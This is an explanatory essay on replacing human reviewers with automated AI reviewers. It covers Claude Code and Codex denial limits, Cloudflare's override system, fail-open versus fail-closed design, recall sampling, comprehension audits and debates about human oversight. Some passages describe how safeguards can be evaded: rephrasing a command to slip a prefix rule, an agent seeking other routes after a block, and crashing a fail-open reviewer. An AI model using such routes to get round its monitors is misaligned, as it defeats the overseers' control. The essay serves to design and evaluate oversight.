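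When a hard rule blocks an action, a user can still leave auto mode and approve it by hand. To prevent that, administrators can add a fixed deny rule, which applies before the classifier checks the action and can't be overridden by any user. A company could easily choose the wrong kind of rule, such as a soft rule against deploying to production, which any developer can defeat by writing a personal exception.

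Administrators can also turn auto mode off for everyone. The classifier ignores rules in a project's own settings files, because otherwise anyone who could change those files could loosen the rules.

Users can require a prompt before particular actions, but the rule can miss some of them. A rule for commands that begin with "git push" matches only the text of the command, so it misses the same push written another way.

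By default, the classifier can't approve deleting critical folders, such as the user's home directory. Anthropic says the user is prompted directly instead, with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, the software denies the deletion and the agent carries on with something else. After three unanswered prompts, the software denies such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message. It may not recognise every dangerous deletion, so this check doesn't replace a sandbox.

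After an ordinary block, the user can find the action in a list of recent denials and let the agent try it again. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the software goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Nobody can change these limits.

The two limits catch different problems. At the 0.4% false block rate that Anthropic measured in March, twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so a very long session could reach that limit by accident. If false blocks were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about 1 in 16 million, so three blocks in a row almost always have a common cause. Either the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't, or the classifier lacks a fact, such as which servers belong to the company. Anthropic says missing context is the usual reason. The user can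 often supply it, so this is a good point to escalate.

The limits protect less when nobody is at the computer. In March, Anthropic described ending unattended runs when they reached a limit. The current rules block the action but let the agent keep working, so it can keep looking for other ways to get the same result.

### Codex after a denial

When the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex denies an action, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. According to OpenAI, the agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. OpenAI reports that in its internal use, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

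Codex interrupts the agent's current turn (its work on one user message) after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews. The second limit depends on the rate of denials, whereas Claude Code counts denials over the whole session, with a limit of twenty. If a reviewer denies 1% of requests, an agent would reach twenty denials after about 2,000 reviews but would almost never reach ten in fifty by chance. Codex's rule therefore suits long sessions better, but an agent that makes an occasional bad request over several hours may never trigger it.

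A timeout counts separately. Codex tells the agent that the reviewer ran out of time and that this doesn't prove the action unsafe.

A Codex user can try to override a denial by entering "/approve" and choosing it from a list of recent denials. The approval covers one retry of exactly that action, and the reviewer checks the retry again. The reviewer takes the user's approval into account but can still deny the action if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

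### Cloudflare's code reviewer

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gives its engineers a much stronger override. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine a pull request for problems such as security flaws and poor performance. A coordinating model removes duplicates and doubtful findings, then decides:

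| What the reviewers found | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only trivial suggestions | Approved |
| Suggestions, or some warnings with no risk to live services | Approved with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Not approved, and any earlier approval by the system withdrawn |
| A critical problem, or a risk to live services | Merge blocked |

A problem is critical if it will cause an outage or if an attacker could exploit it. The system is biased towards approval, so a single warning in otherwise clean code doesn't stop a change.

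If a human reviewer comments "break glass", Cloudflare's system approves the change regardless of what the AI found. Cloudflare built this for urgent fixes and for times when the AI isn't working. Unlike in Codex, no reviewer reconsiders the request. Cloudflare can allow this partly because the comment records who overrode the AI, and that person is an engineer who can read the code.

Cloudflare's engineers overrode the automated reviewer 288 times in its first 30 days, across 48,095 pull requests, or 0.6%. This low rate provides less support for the reviewer than it appears to, because most of those pull requests gave nobody a reason to override anything. A more useful rate would divide the overrides by the number of blocked or unapproved changes, which Cloudflare doesn't give. If there were 3,000 such changes and every override concerned one of them, engineers would have overridden nearly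 10%.

Some of the 288 uses of "break glass" may also not reflect disagreement with the reviewer. The system looks for the comment before the review starts, so an engineer in a hurry or facing an outage could have used it with no verdict to disagree with. The count also leaves out any overrides made by replying to a finding. When a developer replies "won't fix", the system treats the finding as resolved. When a developer replies "I disagree", the coordinator reads the argument and either accepts it or replies with a counterargument.

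Cloudflare enforces new rules gradually. Reimann explains in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that the company's AI reviewer at first only comments on violations of a new engineering standard. It can withhold approval only after the company promotes the standard to "enforced", and then only for requirements the standard marks as mandatory. In about four months, the reviewer flagged close to 230,000 violations and withheld approval over almost 16,000 (7%) of them. The delay gives teams time to adapt, and it would also let the company find rules that produce false alarms before those alarms hold up work.

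### When the reviewer breaks down

A reviewer can also fail to return a verdict, because a server is down or the reviewer's answer is unreadable. A system fails open if it then releases the output without review, and fails closed if it blocks the output.

The coding agents mostly fail closed, meaning they block an action when its review fails. In the first version of Codex's reviewer, introduced by the code change *Add guardian approval MVP*, a timeout, a failed start, a malformed answer or any other error blocks the action. Claude Code denies the action when a review running on Anthropic's servers returns no verdict. According to Anthropic, it stops the turn after ten such responses in a row.

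Claude Code also has exceptions that show why one policy may not suit a whole system. If it can't shorten a long conversation enough for its own classifier, it shows an ordinary approval request to a user at the keyboard. If the classifier is unavailable when a second agent finishes a delegated task, the first agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work. Blocking the report wouldn't undo anything the second agent had done.

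Whether the bank should fail open or closed depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose its reviewer is down while the assistant drafts 1,000 replies, one of which is bad. If the bank fails open, the bad reply goes out, which costs $100 if it misquotes a fee. If the bank fails closed, it blocks 999 good replies, which costs about $10,000 at $10 each. Failing closed would be cheaper only if the bad reply cost more than about $10,000. That is unlikely for a misquoted fee but quite possible for a mistake by an agent with access to customer accounts.

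This calculation holds only if breakdowns are accidental. If a system fails open, an attacker can get past the reviewer by crashing it, perhaps with an enormous document, instead of fooling it. A reviewer that guards against deliberate attacks should therefore usually fail closed, even when bad outputs are rare.

Handing the case to a person avoids both losses, as long as someone is available and the queue stays short. Another option is a backup reviewer, such as the older model from the same family that Cloudflare's system switches to when the usual one is overloaded. Cloudflare's staff can also cut off a whole AI provider within seconds. But the backup may miss more than the usual model, so the organisation needs to know which verdicts came from it.

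### What an override record should hold

GitLab's *Exceptions and bypass in MR approval policies* proposes letting named people bypass the approval rules for code in critical situations, while the software keeps an audit trail. To be useful later, the record of an override should include:

- the exact version of the output, and the material the reviewer had when it judged it;
- the verdict, the reasons, and the model and rules that produced them;
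- who overrode the verdict, with what authority and why;
- whether the override covers one case or future ones too;
- what happened afterwards.

The last item is the easiest to neglect because someone has to fill it in later. Without it, the bank can count its overrides but can't tell whether its employees or its reviewer was usually right. The record should also include cases where a person stopped something that the reviewer had passed, since these are direct evidence of misses.

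Product logs often serve a different purpose. Codex's list holds up to ten recent denials per conversation, which is enough for a user who wants to retry one but not for someone investigating an accident months later. Cloudflare's tracking software times out after two seconds to avoid delaying engineers. This is reasonable for cost statistics, but an override record should be saved before the override takes effect. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the record. Claude Code's classifier, for example, blocks writes to session transcripts by default.

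Even a complete record doesn't explain a low override rate. If people override only wrong verdicts, then

override rate = share of verdicts that are wrong × share of wrong verdicts that people notice.

Suppose the bank's employees override 5 of 1,000 verdicts. Perhaps 5 were wrong and the employees noticed them all, or 100 were wrong and they noticed one in twenty. The override rate is 0.5% in both cases, so the bank has to measure the reviewer's errors in a way that doesn't depend on employees noticing them.

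### Sampling what the reviewer passed

Checking flagged cases doesn't measure a reviewer's recall. The employee can read all 48 replies that the bank's reviewer stopped and find the 8 bad ones, but those 48 don't show how many bad replies the reviewer missed. Its recall would be 80% if it had missed 2 and about 4% if it had missed 200.

To find misses, people have to re-examine a random sample of what the reviewer passed. Often they will find no errors, and the question is then how much a clean sample proves. If a share *p* of all passes are bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen passes are all good is

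(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. That value is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 sampled passes contain no errors, the error rate among passes is below about 1%. If 3,000 contain none, it is below about 0.1%. At a minute per reply, the smaller sample takes 5 hours to check and the larger one takes 50.

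A limit of 0.1% is little evidence of high recall when bad outputs are rare. For every 10,000 replies, the bank's reviewer passes 9,952. If 0.1% of those were bad, it would pass about ten bad replies for every eight it stopped, and its recall would be only 44%. It actually passes two bad replies, or about one in every 5,000 passes. At that rate, a sample of 300 passes would contain no bad replies about 94% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 about 55% of the time. To show that the rate is as low as one in 5,000, the bank would need about 15,000 passes with no bad replies among them, which it could collect over several months if it didn't change the reviewer during that time.

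The rule also assumes that the people who check the sample catch every error. If they catch only 60%, as the employee in an earlier example did, 3,000 clean passes support a limit of about 0.17%. They will probably catch fewer if they know that the reviewer passed every reply they see. The bank should therefore mix in some replies that the reviewer stopped and hide all the verdicts.

A sample of 3,000 replies is still valid if it contains one bad reply, but the highest plausible error rate rises to 0.16%. The bad reply may be more useful than the statistic, because the bank can look for others like it.

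### Planted errors

An organisation can measure recall with far fewer checks by planting errors. The bank might write 100 replies with wrong fees, mix them with real drafts and count how many the reviewer stops. If it stops 80, its true recall on replies of that kind is probably between about 71% and 87%. A random sample would need about 100,000 real replies to include 100 bad ones.

Planted errors can test people as well. If the bank adds a few to the replies the reviewer has passed, it can measure how many the employee still catches. That number partly determines whether a reviewer does more good than harm. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands tested human approval in much the same way. The bank would need a dependable way to remove planted replies before they reached a customer.

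This method only tests for errors that people have thought to plant. A reviewer may catch every swapped fee but miss replies that quote last year's fee. Employees may also learn to recognise the planted errors, especially if the bank reuses them. Random samples are inefficient but can reveal kinds of error that nobody expected, so the bank needs both methods.

A third source of evidence is errors that come to light by themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) discusses, among other ideas, a retrospective that starts from known defects and examines how much human and automated review each one had received. This takes few resources, but it works only after the harm has occurred, and only for defects that someone has noticed.

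### Testing whether people still understand

All these checks need people who can recognise an error. Bodkin and colleagues worry that the leading AI companies are losing such people, because AI now writes most of their code and staff may approve work they don't understand. In October 2026 they proposed directly testing how well staff understand the work.

As evidence that human attention is thinning, they studied pull requests in 2,135 open-source repositories from organisations that develop AI. They separated changes with traces of AI authorship from other changes, and set aside 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. The table gives the share of merged changes that a person other than the author reviewed, and the number of comments people made per 1,000 lines of the reviewed changes:

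| | Reviewed, March 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments, March 2024 | Comments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of AI | – | 71.2% | – | 1.44 |
| Other changes | 78.0% | 78.8% | 3.90 | 1.82 |
| High-volume accounts | 48.2% | 19.8% | 1.35 | 0.80 |

The figures on how often people review changes are less alarming than they look. When Bodkin and colleagues weight repositories by their number of regular contributors, the gap between AI-written and other changes disappears, and the review rate is about 78% for both. The sharp drop for high-volume accounts comes largely from repositories that joined the data later. In repositories active throughout, the share reviewed fell only from 48.6% to 43.6%. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the "other" changes include an unknown amount of AI-written code.

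The fall in comments is more consistent, but part of it comes from longer changes. The average reviewed change without traces of AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell by only about a quarter, from roughly 1.4 to 1.1. AI-written changes received about the same number. Reviewers may have lost little if the extra lines are mostly generated files, which the study counts, but if the lines are important code, people are now discussing much less of it. The data don't show which is true. Fewer comments also don't necessarily mean less understanding, since a reviewer who understands a change perfectly may have nothing to say about it.

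A comprehension audit tries to establish whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and study it without telling the team. They then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of up to 90 minutes, similar to the oral defence of a thesis. The team has to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made the choices they did. They can use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. At least one of them has to be able to explain each important aspect of the work. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field can.

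In one fictional example, an audit finds a flaw that ordinary review missed. A team has built software, about 70% of it written by AI, that runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. The team's leader says that unfinished runs are left out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where the code excludes them, a colleague discovers that the code instead fills in their missing scores with the median of the finished runs. An unfinished run could therefore rank first, and nobody knows whether one has. The team fails the audit, although people had reviewed every pull request and the automated tests had passed.

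After a failure, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything. Teams can appeal. Individuals shouldn't face discipline, since fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

Auditors would examine only a sample of projects, so the arithmetic is the same as for sampled passes. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Audits are therefore better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than at finding a single team that no longer understands its work, unless auditors have another reason to suspect that team.

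No company has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of at least 22 audits would take three months, about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time at the company. They accept that a pilot that found no gaps couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may also hesitate to fail it.

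The proposal is for leading AI companies. Extending it to everyone who uses AI to write software would probably not be easy, according to the proposal, because expert auditors are scarce. The bank could still use the basic test by asking whoever set the reviewer's threshold at 0.7 to explain, without AI, why they chose that number, which kinds of error the reviewer tends to miss and what happens to a reply when the reviewer is down. If nobody can answer, employees may still have the authority to override a verdict, but they will have little idea when to do so.

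## Arguments for and against replacing the person

Arguments for letting an automated reviewer decide alone are mostly about accuracy. Those for keeping a person also involve accuracy, along with responsibility, what organisations owe the people they make decisions about, and what happens to human skill over time. Both sets of arguments depend on premises that hold only for some kinds of output.

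### The argument from accuracy

The argument for replacement has three premises:

1. The reviewer makes fewer mistakes than the people who would otherwise decide.
2. A decision should go to whoever makes fewer mistakes.
3. Removing the person loses nothing else that matters much.

If all three are true, the automated reviewer's verdict should take effect on its own. The relevant comparison is with the people who would actually do the job, working through a long queue, rather than with an expert who has plenty of time. By that comparison, Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers supports the argument, since the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers refused 13.6%.

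On other tasks, people are still ahead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for research on AI safety. Ten researchers scored proposals that a model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher scored one proposal much higher than the other and was strongly confident. The paper estimates that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, preferred it 60% of the time. No other model clearly beat chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

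Each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real. Part of that gap seems to come from the models focusing on how well each proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 judged 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions correctly, but it seems to have got only about four of the other 18 right, far fewer than it would have by guessing.

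AI has already overtaken experts on a closely related task. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and learn from the results, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. It compared the models with the best attempt by a human expert on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline, using computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much.

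Both studies measure what researchers call taste, but a company that tested its reviewer only on designing experiments would badly overestimate how well the reviewer judges proposals. The difference probably arises because an experiment produces a result that shows the model whether it was right. A proposal for safety research has no result yet, so Baig and colleagues had to use other people's opinions as the standard.

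A defender of replacement can reply that the premise was always about a particular task, and that an organisation should hand over only the tasks where its automated reviewer does better than the person. This is a good reply, but it requires the organisation to measure performance on each task separately.

The 77% figure also overstates how reliable people are. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance, before the discussions and without selecting for confidence. If a company asked a single researcher to choose between two ordinary proposals, another researcher might well choose differently. Keeping one person in the process may therefore do little for accuracy on such a task.

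### Rare disasters and repeated mistakes

A lower error rate doesn't always mean less harm. Suppose the bank's employees get 200 of 10,000 replies wrong and the reviewer gets 100 wrong. If each of the employees' mistakes costs $10, the total is $2,000. If 99 of the reviewer's mistakes cost $10 each but the other leads a customer to send their savings to a fraudster, at a cost of $50,000, the reviewer's total is about $51,000.

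The argument for replacement still holds if it is based on expected harm rather than the number of mistakes. But then the bank has to know how often the reviewer makes the very expensive mistake. If it happens once in 10,000 replies, a test on 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of missing it, in which case the reviewer will look better than the employees.

An automated reviewer can also make the same mistake for every customer. Suppose the bank introduces a new charge and 10,000 customers ask about it on the same day. If 100 employees each answer 100 customers, and each employee has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the charge, the bank can expect 100 wrong answers. A single automated reviewer with a 0.5% chance of getting the charge wrong would give 50 wrong answers on average, but that average comes from a 99.5% chance of no wrong answers and a 0.5% chance of 10,000. If the employees' misunderstandings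 are independent, the chance that ten or more of them get it wrong is less than one in a million.

Employees' errors aren't fully independent, because a badly written memo can mislead all of them. A repeated mistake is also easier to fix, since the bank can correct the automated reviewer once instead of finding each confused employee. How much harm the mistake does depends largely on how soon someone notices it.

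Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to flag people for fraud and send them questionnaires, often to mailboxes they didn't check. As a result, many of the people best placed to notice a mistake didn't see the accusation. If they didn't reply, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no person involved. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93% of these fraud findings to be wrong.

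Of the fraud findings that a person had reviewed, 44% were still wrong, compared with 93% of the others. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of how much review helped. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud decision. On these figures, that would have prevented many errors but still left an appalling error rate.

### When people's judgment is the standard

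Sometimes the right answer is whatever people want. If the bank wants to send whichever of two apologies customers would prefer, the reviewer can't make a better choice than the customers, because their preference determines which one is right.

But the reviewer may still predict the customers' preference better than the employee does. Similarly, a model could in principle score above 77% on the research proposals by predicting the researchers' preferences better than their own colleagues can. Baig and colleagues suggest that a model that predicted experts well could substitute for their feedback. So a person doesn't necessarily have to decide each case, even though people set the standard. But the organisation has to keep asking people what they prefer, because their preferences change. Some of the researchers changed their scores after a colleague pointed out something they had misread,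 and a model trained only on their first scores would have learned those misreadings.

Prediction is also limited because some decisions count only if a particular person makes them. The reviewer might correctly predict that a customer would agree to close an old account, but the customer hasn't agreed until the bank asks and they say yes. The same is true when an agent needs a developer's permission to delete their files.

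### The argument for keeping the person

People who want a person to decide give three main reasons:

- someone must answer for the outcome;
- people catch mistakes that machines miss;
- organisations owe a human judgment to those affected by their decisions.

Any one of these three separate arguments might be enough to justify keeping the person in a particular case. All three are reasons to doubt that removing the person loses nothing else important, and the claim about catching mistakes also bears on whether the person or the automated review is more accurate.

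The claim that people can oversee algorithms effectively faces the most contrary evidence. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. All 41 rely on the assumption that such oversight works, but Green argues that most research shows people can't provide it effectively.

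People with the power to override an algorithm often use it in the wrong cases. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were right about three times as often as they actually were. When judges in several parts of the United States overrode risk-assessment algorithms, they often did so to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

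The evidence is mixed. Green cites a study of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of its errors. Much of the other evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge has nothing to check such a prediction against, which helps explain why Green considers it harder to evaluate an algorithm's prediction than to make one's own. An employee who checks a quoted charge against the fee sheet has a much easier task.

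People can also help when they have information that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment assuming that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one can correct the estimate. This depends on whether the doctor knows the patient and has time to think about the assumption, not on the doctor's general accuracy.

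### How oversight can excuse a bad system

Green also objects that requiring human oversight can make an organisation comfortable with a system it shouldn't use at all. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score from COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people. The court was worried about errors and bias in the scores, so it required judges to use their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, on the grounds that he would have received the same one without the score.

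Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score can't change a sentence, the court has no reason to use it. If it can, the judge has to correct the errors that worried the court, and the evidence suggests that judges won't. Green advises improving an algorithm that needs frequent overrides, or no longer using it.

Supporters of oversight can reply that a weak safeguard is better than none, as Michigan's figures suggest. Whether they are right depends on what the organisation would do otherwise. If Michigan would have run its system anyway, adding people who caught some of the errors was an improvement. But if an agency adopts a bad system only because a person will check it, adding that person may cause more harm than their checking prevents. The bank should therefore ask whether it would use its automated reviewer without an employee checking the reviewer's work. If not, it needs good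 evidence that the employee catches the mistakes it is worried about.

### Blame without control

Keeping a human decision-maker so that someone can answer for the outcome has a similar weakness. The researcher M. C. Elish calls the nearest operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed, bought and installed it.

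In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues write that the captain had chosen to run an error-prone navigation system in manual mode, without knowing that this removed safeguards and let steering control pass between stations unnoticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

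Green describes a similar reaction in Detroit, where police arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed careless investigators, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the companies behind the software blamed its operators. The investigators could have done better, but they hadn't chosen the system.

If a bank employee has only a few seconds to check and sign each letter, a wronged customer can blame the employee for a mistake they had little chance to catch. But punishing the employee wouldn't make the next letter any better.

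According to Crootof and colleagues, it can be fair to hold a person responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. For most replies, the manager who chose the reviewer, set its threshold and decided how many employees to hire comes closer to meeting these conditions than any employee. The bank can hold that manager responsible without assigning a person to every case. This wouldn't entirely satisfy a customer who wants to know why their application failed, because the manager never saw it. The bank would also need someone who can reopen the file and explain the decision.

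### Overseeing the institution

Green proposes moving most of the oversight to before an agency adopts the system, but doesn't conclude that governments should remove people and let algorithms run alone.

In the first stage, the agency would have to justify in a written report why an algorithm should be part of the decision. If people will oversee the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that they are able to. It would test this in experiments, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the system. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. Green models this stage on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. After adopting an algorithm, the agency would also have to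 monitor how people use it.

The right division of labour depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes, and how much discretion the decision needs:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides all or most cases | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

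Answering a question about a listed fee takes almost no discretion, so a well-tested automated reviewer could decide nearly all such replies. When a customer asks the bank to waive a late charge because they were in hospital, someone needs to weigh the circumstances. Under Green's scheme, a person should decide that request, even if the automated reviewer is excellent.

Green also wants to prohibit some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police. Green thinks these uses violate people's rights even when the technology works, so greater accuracy or better supervision wouldn't make them acceptable.

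The scheme is for governments, and a private bank has no city council to answer to. The bank could still require the written evidence and have someone outside the project approve it. But approval can become a formality for a committee as easily as for a clerk. However, committees are less likely to get tired of reading, because they make a few large decisions instead of thousands of small ones.

### What the person is there to do

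Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people should delegate decisions to machines. Their complaint is that lawmakers add a person to an automated process without stating what the person is for. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over in a breakdown, giving reasons and helping users to deal with the system. Four of the roles matter most here, and each needs a different design:

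| Purpose | What the person needs | A design for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Evidence, time and the power to change the result | An employee decides the replies that people judge better than the reviewer does |
| Accountability | Control over how the system works | A named manager answers for the reviewer and its threshold |
| Dignity | Contact with the person affected, and a willingness to listen | An employee hears from an applicant before the bank refuses a card |
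| Slowing the process | The power to hold things up | An employee releases large payments by hand |

An employee who is good at one of these jobs may be useless for another. An employee who is there to slow down payments doesn't have to be more accurate than the automated reviewer, and an automatic one-hour delay might work just as well. An employee who hears applicants' side of the story needs patience and some discretion, and the bank shouldn't judge the result only by how many errors it prevents. If the bank only requires that "a person must approve every case", it will probably slow decisions down and achieve very little else.

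Dignity is the hardest of these purposes to define. In the strong version of the argument, letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats them as an object, while a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. In the weaker version, respect depends on what the human does, such as considering unusual circumstances or letting the applicant object. The strong version implies that even a clerk who never opens the file adds some dignity, which is hard to believe. The weaker version is more plausible, but it implies that an automated process with a good hearing could treat people better than a hurried clerk.

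Neither version applies to everything an automated reviewer checks. Crootof and colleagues point out that an incoming missile has no claim to a human decision before an automated defence system shoots it down. A pull request has no such claim either, so a software company needs a different reason to have people read its code.

Another of the nine roles is to protect the person's own job. People seldom give this reason, and are more likely to claim that they are needed to catch the machine's mistakes. The bank can test that claim. If it is false, the employees may still have a good case for keeping their jobs, but it is a case about employment, and keeping them in the role may mean that the bank's customers get wrong answers.

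### The person the decision is about

Most of the debate concerns how to divide control between the machine and the employee. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that this focuses on the wrong person. Research on human oversight usually examines whether the judge, doctor or recruiter still exercises good judgment with an AI's help, whereas Ji asks whether the defendant, patient or applicant can understand, question and influence the decision.

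The bank could satisfy every demand for human oversight and still do badly on this test. A clerk might read the entire application, have full power to overrule the system, and refuse the card for a reason the applicant never learns. Giving the clerk more control helps the applicant only if the clerk uses it on the applicant's behalf.

One answer is recourse, or telling people what they could change to get a different result. The bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the card if they had owed $2,000 less. Ji considers this an advance but points out that it takes the goal for granted. It tells people how to qualify for the card but doesn't let them question whether the bank's test of a good borrower is sensible. Ji's argument is philosophical and offers no evidence about how people fare under different systems. It mainly concerns decisions that shape a life, such as choosing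 a career. For a credit card, a clear reason and a fair appeal may be enough.

An organisation can automate its first decision and still let people appeal to a person. This weakens the claim that organisations owe everyone a human judgment from the start, since many applicants would presumably prefer a quick, accurate answer with a good appeal to a slow answer from a clerk. But Green warns that appeals put the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. Many don't know that they can appeal or can't afford to, and the harm continues while they wait. Michigan's system gave people a chance to reply, but this didn't help anyone who didn't see the questionnaire.

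The bank could instead show applicants the figures that the producing system is about to use, and let them correct mistakes before it decides. This would give applicants some control and might catch errors that both the reviewer and the clerk would miss. If the system misreads an income of $60,000 as $6,000, for example, the applicant is the person most likely to notice. The bank would have to verify the corrections, because some applicants would be tempted to overstate their income.

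### Losing the ability to judge

The arguments so far compare people and automated reviewers at a single moment. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how automation affects people over time. Designers automate most of a job and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate, along with the tiring work of watching the machine. The operator no longer practises the skills of the job but still needs them when something unusual goes wrong. Operators of automated systems may therefore need more training than their predecessors.

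Recent evidence from medicine suggests that using AI may weaken doctors' own skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors carried out without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced an AI system to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the system and in 22.4% in the three months after. The two groups of patients may have differed in ways that the study couldn't account for, so the drop doesn't prove that the AI weakened the doctors' skills.

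Practice can also improve people's judgment. The fact-checkers in Google DeepMind's experiments became noticeably more accurate on their own as they checked more sentences. An employee who sees only the few replies the reviewer refers gets much less of this practice and hardly ever sees a normal reply.

A division of work that was sensible when the bank introduced it can stop being sensible if employees lose skill. In the earlier example of 200 doubtful replies, the employee would get 150 right and the reviewer 140. If the employee's accuracy on such replies falls from 75% to 65% over three years, the employee gets only 130 right, and the bank would do better to let the reviewer decide them. The measurements would then support replacement, but only because the bank's own arrangement had made its employees worse at judging replies. New employees are a bigger problem, since they may never have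 learned to judge ordinary replies.

A defender of replacement might answer that skills often disappear without much harm. Few people can do long division quickly, and calculators have made this unimportant. The comparison works if the reviewer is as dependable as a calculator and the bank never needs anyone to check it. But the bank needs people who can judge replies when the reviewer is down, when the bank introduces a product that is new to the reviewer, and when it measures how often the reviewer is wrong. If those people have lost the skill, the bank can no longer tell whether replacing them was a mistake.

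The remedy is to give people ordinary work that they don't strictly need to do. American rules on train-control systems, which Crootof and colleagues discuss, require designers to keep the operator actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, so that the operator stays aware of what the train is doing. The bank could have each employee judge 200 randomly chosen replies a month without seeing the reviewer's verdict. At a minute each, this would take a little over three hours. The bank could also use their judgments to look for the reviewer's mistakes.

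Random replies won't prepare anyone for events that almost never happen, such as an agent freezing thousands of accounts by mistake. The bank would have to stage exercises for those, much as airlines have pilots practise engine failures in simulators, even though most pilots will never experience one.
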